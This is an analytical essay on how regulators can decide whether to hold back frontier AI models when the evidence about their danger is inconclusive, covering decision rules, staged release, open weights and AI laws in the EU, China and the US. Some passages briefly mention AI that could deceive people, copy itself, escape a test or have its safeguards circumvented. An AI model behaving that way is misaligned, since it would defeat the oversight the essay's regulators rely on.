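If experts can say only that *p* lies between 0.01% and 2%, the expected loss from releasing the model is between $10 million and $2 billion. The $1 billion cost of holding it falls inside that range, so expected loss does not decide the matter. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) warn in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. An official who picked a number in the middle and treated it as known would therefore reach a less credible conclusion.

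Dominitz and Manski recommend first discarding any option that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse. If a hold removes all the danger, this step discards nothing. If it removes only half, holding has an expected loss of $1 billion + *p* × $50 billion. This equals the expected loss from releasing the model when *p* is 2% and exceeds it everywhere else in the range, so the regulator can release the model without a better estimate of *p*. Dominitz and Manski say that no rule for choosing among the remaining options is best in every case, and that a rule can at most be reasonable.

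One such rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Releasing the model could cost $100 billion and holding it costs $1 billion, so the regulator holds it. But this rule ignores probability, so it would give the same answer if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion or if the hold cost $99 billion. If the hold only halves the probability, the disaster could still happen afterward, for a total loss of $101 billion, so the rule recommends releasing the model. It would recommend release even if the hold removed 99.99% of the danger.

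A milder rule compares expected losses at the highest probability the experts consider credible. At 2%, releasing costs $2 billion and holding costs $1 billion. This rule takes likelihood into account but gives much power to whoever sets the top of the range, where the evidence is usually weakest. Moving the top from 0.9% to 1.1% would change the decision from release to hold. The regulator could instead treat both options as acceptable whenever the range includes the break-even point, but then the official would decide by personal leaning.

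A third rule uses regret, the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available. If *p* is 2%, releasing the model costs $1 billion more than holding it. If *p* is 0.01%, holding costs $990 million more than releasing. Under this rule, the regulator chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it holds the model, by a margin of $10 million. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes this rule as less conservative than the worst-case one. With these numbers, the rule is equivalent to comparing the midpoint of the range, 1.005%, with 1%.

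Oddly, the regret rule can also reverse its ranking of two options when a third becomes available. Suppose the top of the range is 1.9%, so that releasing narrowly beats holding. The regulator then learns that it could release the model only to vetted users, which would cost $200 million and remove 80% of the danger. This new option raises the maximum regret of a full release from $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion, so holding now ranks above full release, although neither of those options has changed.

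| Rule | Hold removes all the danger | Hold halves the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Least bad outcome | Hold ($1 billion against $100 billion) | Release ($100 billion against $101 billion) |
| Lowest expected loss at 2% | Hold ($1 billion against $2 billion) | Tie ($2 billion each) |
| Smallest maximum regret | Hold ($0.99 billion against $1 billion) | Release (zero against $0.995 billion) |

All three rules favour holding in the middle column, and none does in the right-hand column. So for this model, the regulator would do better to find out how much a hold would achieve than to argue about which rule to adopt.

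Regulators can also combine averaging with a maximum-regret rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared climate policies using 100 model structures. It averaged over uncertain numbers within each structure but did not assign probabilities to the structures, and it ranked the policies by maximum regret. An AI regulator could similarly average over measured success rates without assigning probabilities to rival theories about whether attackers would use the model at all.

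### What a test is worth

A hold can be worthwhile because of what the regulator learns during it. Suppose the regulator thinks two theories about the model are equally likely, and *p* is 2% under one and 0.01% under the other. The average is 1.005%, so holding the model for the month is very slightly better than releasing it.

Suppose also that by the end of the first week, when the hold has cost $250 million, a test would reveal which theory is right. If *p* is 2%, the regulator holds the model for the full month, which costs $1 billion in total. If *p* is 0.01%, the regulator releases the model after the first week, and the total expected loss is $260 million. The average of the two is $630 million, which is $370 million less than the cost of holding the model for the month whatever the test shows.

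Tests are rarely that good. If this one gave the right answer 80% of the time, it would still save about $170 million. At 60%, it would make things worse, since the regulator would sometimes release the model because of a wrong result.

If the hold removes only half the danger, even a perfect test is worthless here, because no result would give the regulator a reason to hold the model. Holding and releasing are equally good at 2%, and releasing is better at 0.01%.

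*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly argues that a company deciding whether to adopt AI benefits from waiting only if it can learn something before a real later decision and has a credible right to make that decision. A regulator in a voluntary scheme lacks that right, so a month of testing may not change the outcome.

### Setting the acceptable risk in advance

A regulator could announce the 1% figure before any developer applies. The figure would be a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. British nuclear regulators use two such thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues explain. They treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such thresholds, many industries require a company to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate"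 to the benefit.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds for AI. A company that fixes its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Thresholds also express different risks in the same units, so that a company does not spend heavily on a small biological risk while neglecting a larger cyber one. They also let developers find the cheapest way to meet them.

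The main objection is still the lack of reliable estimates, partly because companies know about their models while governments know about the attackers. A threshold also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. In the example, a developer whose honest estimate is 1.2% would only have to lower it to 0.9%, which would be easy when the top of the experts' range is 200 times the bottom. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack.

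They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the threshold might require the developer to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests. This seems right, because a strict rule gives no clear answer when the range of estimates includes values above and below the threshold. But people can easily ignore a threshold that only informs, so anyone who proceeds above it should at least have to explain why in writing.

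They would also set stricter limits where the harm is large or irreversible, to leave a margin of safety. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends such margins too. The Dutch nuclear rule includes one by requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely, whereas minimising expected loss would require it to be only ten times less likely.

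Practice has changed little since then. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on whether a harm is possible and often leave out what makes it more or less likely. The Frontier Model Forum agrees in its *Issue Brief* that risk thresholds relate most directly to effects on society, but considers them hard to implement. People also disagree about who should set them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, while the 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither governments nor companies should set thresholds alone.

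Some recent proposals use numbers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a 1% limit on existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors, and acknowledges that this may be hard to do competently. The limit is very loose by the standards of other industries. A company that stayed at this limit for a year would run an 11% risk, and five such companies would together run a 45% risk if their risks were independent.

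Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success. For Claude Mythos Preview, they get $67.9 billion in extra cyber damage a year if the public could use the model without special safeguards. They present this figure as an illustration, and it is shaky because they chose most of the inputs themselves and left out any benefit to defenders. The same method gives about $50 billion for a model that never completes the test attack they use to measure capability, so most of the estimate does not depend on that measurement. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

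### What a refusal costs

The $1 billion in the example stands for everything people lose during the hold. Some benefits are only delayed by a month, but a patient who needed a diagnosis that month may lose the benefit for good. The developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of these losses because it leaves out much of the value of scientific advances and includes sales that go to a competitor.

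Long delays can greatly reduce the benefits customers get from AI. One policy in Gan's scenario keeps the risk below the ceiling by doing safety research first and developing stronger models later. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. Anyone who believes the 75% estimate would accept that tradeoff, but someone who thinks the original risk is 1% would consider the two-year delay a waste.

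In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro prefers repairing old and badly written software to restricting models, a view similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. A hold can also slow those repairs, because defenders need the same tools as attackers. If defenders would have used the model to prevent $500 million of damage during the month, the hold costs $1.5 billion and the break-even point rises to 1.5%.

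Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, wants mandatory vetting but would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first. That answers the objection for a power company, but less so for a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, since neither is likely to get early access.

Castro also expects foreign developers to keep releasing models, including open ones, so American firms would bear the burden of approval while attackers got similar tools elsewhere. This marginal-risk argument lowers *r* in the formula. If there is a 50% chance that an equally dangerous open model will appear during the hold and cause the same damage, the hold removes only half the danger. If the chance is 90%, holding makes sense only when *p* is above 10%.

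The strength of this argument depends on how far behind the rivals are. If they are six months behind, a one-month hold gives defenders time to fix the flaws the new model can find. An early release may also help rivals catch up by distilling the model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which each developer weighs the prize for being first against a catastrophe that would harm them all. Such a race is a better reason for an agreement between governments than for any one release.

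Requiring approval may also protect large companies. A start-up with one model may run out of money during a six-month delay that a company with other products can survive. Castro adds that aircraft reviews take five to nine years, that developers would compete for influence with regulators, and that politicians could hold up a company they disliked. Sexton wants rules that do not deter responsible competitors, but concedes that agencies can be slow and that the White House might interfere.

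Sexton answers that the White House already does. In June, officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, and they later lifted the controls without explaining what had changed. A legal process with published reasons would make such decisions easier to challenge. This is a good reply to Castro as long as the new process replaces the old powers. If a vetting law left export controls available for the same purpose, officials would have two ways to block a model.

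### Staged release, conditions and time limits

A regulator can often get most of the protection of a refusal at a lower cost. The staged release mentioned earlier gives vetted users the model for a month, costs $200 million, and removes 80% of the danger. Its expected loss is $200 million + *p* × $20 billion, which is lower than that of a full release when *p* is above 0.25% and lower than that of a full hold when *p* is below 4%. Staged release therefore has a lower expected loss than the hold throughout the experts' range, and its maximum regret is only about $190 million. The worst-case rule still favours the hold, because a disaster remains possible under staged release.

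These results depend on the 80%. Anterola and colleagues estimate how much the form of access matters for Mythos Preview:

| Who can use the model | Estimated extra cyber damage per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion |
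| The developer only | Under $0.01 billion |

The differences between the rows are their own guesses, so the table does not show that vetting works. They also assume that vetting removes 99.9% of the danger from unskilled attackers but only 91% of the danger from the most sophisticated ones, since a foreign intelligence service can set up a company that looks legitimate. A regulator that mainly fears states should expect less from vetting. Neither staged release nor refusal does much to stop a model from causing harm inside the developer's offices. As Gan points out, even a pause in development leaves the risk from models that are already running.

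Staged release also produces information that a hold cannot. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by using a technology from learning by waiting. Using it more widely may do irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. They prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the technology can spread in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds whatever the developer knows privately, and for a wide range of developers who care too little about harm to others. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the policy later, so developers can believe it will last.

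But the regulator in this model starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous, so the proof is more useful for dealing with a secretive or selfish developer than with a risk that nobody can quantify. Also, in a real staged release, the regulator learns mostly about vetted users, who behave better than attackers.

Conditions such as safety filters, usage records and rapid incident reporting can reduce the danger further, and they cost less than keeping people out. But they are useful only to the extent that the regulator can check them. Anterola and colleagues calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring their estimate below $1 billion, and they say that only independent audits could establish whether any existing system does this.

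A time limit matters because each extra month of withholding a model usually brings less benefit. Suppose that each month of safety work halves the remaining danger and costs $1 billion. The first month is worthwhile only if the original *p* is above 2%, the second only if it is above 4%, and the third only if it is above 8%. Each extension therefore needs a stronger case than the last, which is a good reason to make a refusal expire unless the regulator renews it. Sexton similarly wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and as reversible as possible.

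Outright refusal is still better in some cases. If *p* were 5%, the full hold would cost $1 billion, while the staged release would have an expected loss of $1.2 billion. A single leak from a vetted user might also be enough to cause the whole disaster, and limiting access would then remove much less than 80% of the danger.

### Why published weights need a stricter standard

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If this would limit the damage to $20 billion, and a hold costing $1 billion would remove the danger, the break-even probability is 5%. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the damage would be the full $100 billion and the break-even probability would be 1%. If publication also doubles the damage, as Anterola and colleagues assume, it falls to 0.5%.

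Delaying publication of the weights also costs less than holding back the model entirely, because most people can use the hosted version in the meantime. If a month's delay costs $200 million, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.1%. So if *p* is between 0.1% and 5%, the same test results could justify releasing the hosted version and delaying publication of the weights.

Waiting also keeps more choices open. A developer that postpones publishing a model's weights can still publish them next month, with another month of evidence from the hosted version, but it cannot recall them once they are published. Hosting is only partly reversible too, since withdrawing a hosted model does not erase the answers it has already given or recover weights that a thief may have copied.

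The regulator should ask for stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights, but this should not become a permanent ban. With published weights, researchers can examine a model directly, users can keep their data private, and no company can cut them off. A hosted version cannot fully provide these benefits, and more of them are lost with every month of delay. The regulator should therefore keep checking whether the delay still achieves anything.

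## What AI laws allow a regulator to refuse

A regulator can act on calculations like these only if the law lets it hold a model back. Among the jurisdictions below, only China makes companies get official acceptance before offering a chatbot to the public, and its tests mostly cover what the chatbot says. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to take the initiative. No US law makes anyone responsible for clearing a model before release, although the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two models in June.

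### The EU can restrict a model but does not approve it

A developer does not need the European Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, and it can work up to a restriction in three steps:

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests documents and information from the developer.
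2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and outside experts can do the work.
3. The Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

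A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending an alert. It needs only "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The standard for requesting measures from a developer is less clear. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". That condition does not apply to requests to restrict or withdraw a model, which the Commission can make whenever "necessary and appropriate".

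Read literally, the law requires the Commission to have more evidence to demand a better filter than to withdraw the whole model from the market. A court would probably not accept that reading. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so judges would expect at least a serious and substantiated concern before a withdrawal. That is close to the standard in *Pfizer*, which required evidence of a risk but not proof.

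The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a "request" under Article 93. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore have to pay up to €1.2 billion. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses to give the AI Office access for an evaluation.

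Notifying the Commission of a model is still not the same as seeking prior approval, because the developer can release the model without waiting for an answer. If the AI Office is busy, the model goes on sale anyway, as a new chemical did under the old American law. Missing evidence gives the AI Office a reason to evaluate the model, but not to refuse it. The Commission can fine a developer that has not tested its model properly, because that breaches the duty to assess systemic risks, but a developer whose thorough tests were inconclusive can keep selling.

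It is also unclear how early the Commission can step in. Stan's article describes a power to evaluate models before release, but Articles 92 and 93 do not mention timing. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complain that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can enforce the rules from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

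The text mostly supports the lawmakers, since Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission has a better case when a model escapes from a test and attacks a real company, because that is no longer just a test. But that argument does not help an official who wants to hold back a worrying model that has not misbehaved in laboratory tests.

So far the AI Office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. A larger group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which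 is a copyright and transparency issue.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 of the AI Office's approximately 125 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. After the American export controls, it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A legal right to examine a model is much less useful when another government can stop the developer from providing the model.

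### China's pass marks

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, this filing works like an application for approval. Officials examine the documents and test the model, and the service cannot launch until they accept the filing, so a provider with missing evidence has to wait.

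A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment must show. It took effect in November 2025 and largely follows a technical document from 2024. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and must judge its compliance with each requirement and attach evidence. Several requirements have numerical pass marks:

| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
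|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

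The test in the last row limits how often a model may refuse a harmless request, and no Western law sets a similar limit. The test's questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a provider cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive.

These marks give developers a clear target but are far too lenient for catastrophic risks. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. It can also pass while refusing only 95% of dangerous requests, which would give a person who made 14 independent attempts a better than even chance of getting an answer. The samples are also so small that a model with a true refusal rate of 94%, which should fail, would pass a 300-question test more than a quarter of the time.

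The standard mainly addresses risks other than catastrophic misuse. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical information. The list does not mention help with biological weapons or hacking. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but it set no pass mark for any of these. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses weapons and loss of control in more detail, but it is guidance and does not determine whether a service can launch.

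Chinese law therefore lets regulators refuse a model when evidence is missing, but they use this power mainly to control content. It does not seem to have stopped many companies, since the Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. The law also has gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. The Interim Measures do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, and because they regulate services, it is unclear how far they cover a developer that only publishes weights.

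### How New York dropped its ban

California's SB 53 does not allow officials to block a release, but it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). If a developer commits in its framework not to release a model above some capability threshold without certain safeguards, releasing one anyway breaks the law. The attorney general can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. These developers all have annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

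So the developer sets the standard the state will judge it by. A developer that makes a precise promise takes a legal risk, while one that promises only to "consider" its test results can release almost anything. California can reduce this problem by requiring detailed frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists how much detail to require among the choices that will shape the law's effect for years.

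The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence: companies disclose how they manage risks, government bodies check those disclosures, and lawmakers can use the results in later laws. This is a reasonable response to developers holding most of the information. But the report also predicts that many governments will want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its release, and SB 53 has no provision for deciding whether to allow a release.

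New York's legislature went further in June 2025 when it passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act. The bill would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model that committed serious crimes without meaningful human intervention. The ban would have covered a developer's own use of its model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

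It would have left developers to judge the risk themselves, with no approval system. The attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court, normally to the civil standard, so the developer would probably have won if the evidence was inconclusive. But a court could have issued an injunction to stop the release, and the penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, which would have helped the attorney general build a case.

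The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban first among the differences from California's bill and called it "strict liability". That label is a little misleading, because a developer could still argue that a risk was not "unreasonable", either because its precautions were good or because the benefits justified the risk. The vagueness of that word was also the best argument against the ban. Nobody had agreed on tests that separate a reasonable risk of a pandemic from an unreasonable one, so a developer would have learned what the law required only from a judge's ruling.

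The ban never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original text and replaced it with text much closer to California's. When Hochul signed the original act, her office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the maximums the legislature had passed.

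Under the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but it does not have to reach any particular decision. The developer can also publish the required summary of its assessments "concurrently with" the release, so state officials may read about an alarming test result on the day the public gets the model.

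The new text improves on the old one in some respects. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. It also sets a sensible baseline for marginal risk. Information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook in its defence but not a rival's chatbot, which prevents some of the drift in standards that occurs when developers compare their models only with each other's.

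*Trust but Verify* says that SB 53 inspired Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI treats the three states' measures as sharing common requirements in a proposal for federal law, which Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines clause by clause. Those requirements include evaluations, published frameworks, audits and incident reports, but not a state veto over releases.

### A federal testing centre that cannot refuse

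The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, cannot stop a release under its voluntary agreements. Its influence depends on whether developers take its findings seriously, and it is poorly placed to make them do so. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it, and the replacement resigned a few months later, according to the Associated Press. The head of its parent institute has run the centre since.

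About five trials like the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues would use up the centre's $10 million a year. Sexton puts the budget at $15 million, which would pay for seven or eight. Testing agents is also expensive. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for it, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

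The centre's decision to stop publishing may matter more than its budget. An agency that can refuse a model can work in private because developers have to satisfy it anyway, but one that can only advise has little leverage over them except publicity. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. More prominence and money wouldn't help the public learn what the centre found, though some people argue that its closer ties to the White House could bring both, and they may be right.

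The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies even more on the companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

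On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies "will aim" to have the committees meet by the same January date. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

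The timing is awkward because each auditor will start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. A more basic weakness is that none of the reported commitments covers what happens to a model when an auditor finds a problem. The company hires the auditor and decides what to do with the findings. The accord could still be useful if the auditors' reports reach people outside the company, because employees and investors would then know when management had ignored a warning.

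Stricter federal rules may follow. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI risks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group may consider whether developers should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. It will also look at the effects of excessive regulation. Such a reporting duty would give officials better information but would not let them refuse a release.

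### What happens when a deadline passes

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, would make testing compulsory for the most capable models once the centre has enough expertise and staff. The centre would evaluate each model before its public release and recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a deadline set by law for any reason, including a lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

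Khan argues that this makes the mandatory evaluation "closer to advisory". She accepts that there is some value in not having a single government censor between a company and its customers. She thinks publicity before release and legal liability afterwards would be enough for most harms, but not for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit cannot undo a pandemic. This seems right, and the developer might not be able to pay for the damage either.

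The deadline also makes the rule least protective when the centre is busiest. Suppose the centre has two teams, each evaluation takes one team six weeks, and the legal limit is eight weeks. If five developers each submit a model in the same week, the teams finish two evaluations by week 6, two more by week 12 and the last by week 18. Three models could therefore go on sale at the end of week 8 without a finished evaluation. This could happen without coordination, since developers often release models close together to keep up with each other.

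Khan suggests a limited extension in place of automatic permission. In the example, a four-week extension would let the teams finish four of the five evaluations but would delay three models by four more weeks. Since 2016, American chemicals law has instead made the company wait until the agency decides, however late that is. This keeps a product from being released just because the agency missed a deadline, but it also lets an agency that is understaffed or dislikes a company hold a product back indefinitely. A fixed extension seems a fair compromise for a hosted model, but for published weights it would be better to make the developer wait until the evaluation is finished.

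The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override them quickly, while the new federal system would take years to build because there is no agreed way to measure some of the main risks, such as loss of control. In the meantime, companies would have no state duties and no working federal ones. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal evaluations begin.

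### Bills that would let the government refuse

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under the bill, the government would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and developers would pay these auditors to check the developers' safety claims. As Sexton explains, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even if it was still in development.

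*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the government stop a model before or after release, but it would do little about uncertainty. An auditor who suspects a danger but cannot establish that it is imminent has nothing to report under this provision, so the developer can go ahead. The bill also counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available", so someone must settle whether it already is before the Secretary can act.

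Sexton mainly objects that neither this bill nor the same representatives' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. His proposal for Third Way, a Washington think tank, would require either the centre or a private auditor to assess whether a model is safe to release. A model that failed would stay off the market. He wants at least $100 million a year for the centre, ten times what the Associated Press says it gets now.

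He is less clear about what should happen when the answer is uncertain. In one place he says vetting should ensure that models "cannot be used to cause catastrophic harm", which no developer could prove. In another he describes the centre as a filter that catches models with "unacceptably high risks", which suggests that the centre would have to find the danger. The two versions would lead to opposite decisions about most frontier models. Legislators who adopted the proposal would have to choose between them, and decide who pays when the centre asks for another trial.

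The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty for releasing a model without complying, even as a free download, would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. According to the article, this would hurt even the largest companies. That may be optimistic, since the minimum penalty over a year is $365 million, less than 2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

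The bill requires developers to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but it does not require the model to pass a test. A developer that cooperated fully and got a worrying result could still release the model. However, the department would by then have the model and the evidence, and Congress could act on them. This is a more modest aim than refusing dangerous models, but it prevents developers from avoiding scrutiny by not taking part.

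The table compares how each law or proposal treats a model whose tests have shown neither danger nor safety.

| Law or proposal | Who has the burden | What can stop a release | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate", probably after serious and substantiated concern | The model stays on sale |
| China's filing rules | Provider | Failure to meet the standard or satisfy officials | The service cannot launch |
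| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | State, to show a breach of duty | No power to block | The model goes on sale |
| New York's original RAISE Act (never in force) | Attorney general | A court finding of unreasonable risk of critical harm | The model goes on sale |
| US testing agreements and White House accord | Nobody | Only the developer's own decision | The developer decides |
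| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | No power to block, though an unfinished evaluation can delay release until the deadline | The model goes on sale |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditor, then the Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The model goes on sale |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Developer, to show that it took part | Failure to take part in testing | The model goes on sale |
| Sexton's mandatory vetting | Not settled | Failing the review | Not settled |

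## How uncertain cases were decided in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI made some of the best-known release decisions of 2025 and 2026 under their own policies, and the US government imposed or requested others. No law written for AI settled any of them. The evidence was inconclusive in every case, so the cases show who had to resolve the uncertainty, how much evidence was enough to restrict a model, which baseline the decision-makers used, and what ended the restriction.

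### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had given any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not clearly rule it out, as it had done for previous models. In one company trial, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high when written with Opus 4 as when written with the internet alone.

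The new safeguards included filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the policy's standard for preventing misuse. Attackers with realistic resources had to be "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools.

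Anthropic thus required proof of safety before it would do without the safeguards. Caution was fairly easy here, since the company had the safeguards ready and could sell the model on the day it announced them. The main drawback was that the filters blocked some users' harmless questions. Without adequate safeguards, the same reasoning would have kept the model off the market, perhaps for months, because of what might have been a false alarm. The case is good evidence that a developer will act on doubt when it can still release the model, but we can infer little from it about what a developer would do if caution meant a long delay.

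### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reported that the finding led OpenAI to test its safeguards more heavily and tighten its internal handling of the model.

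OpenAI then ran more tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, and the company released it two days later. A Critical rating determines which safeguards a model needs and does not forbid its release. OpenAI had slowed the release while the danger was only possible, and it ended the hold because it judged its safeguards to be good enough, even though the evidence about the model had become more worrying.

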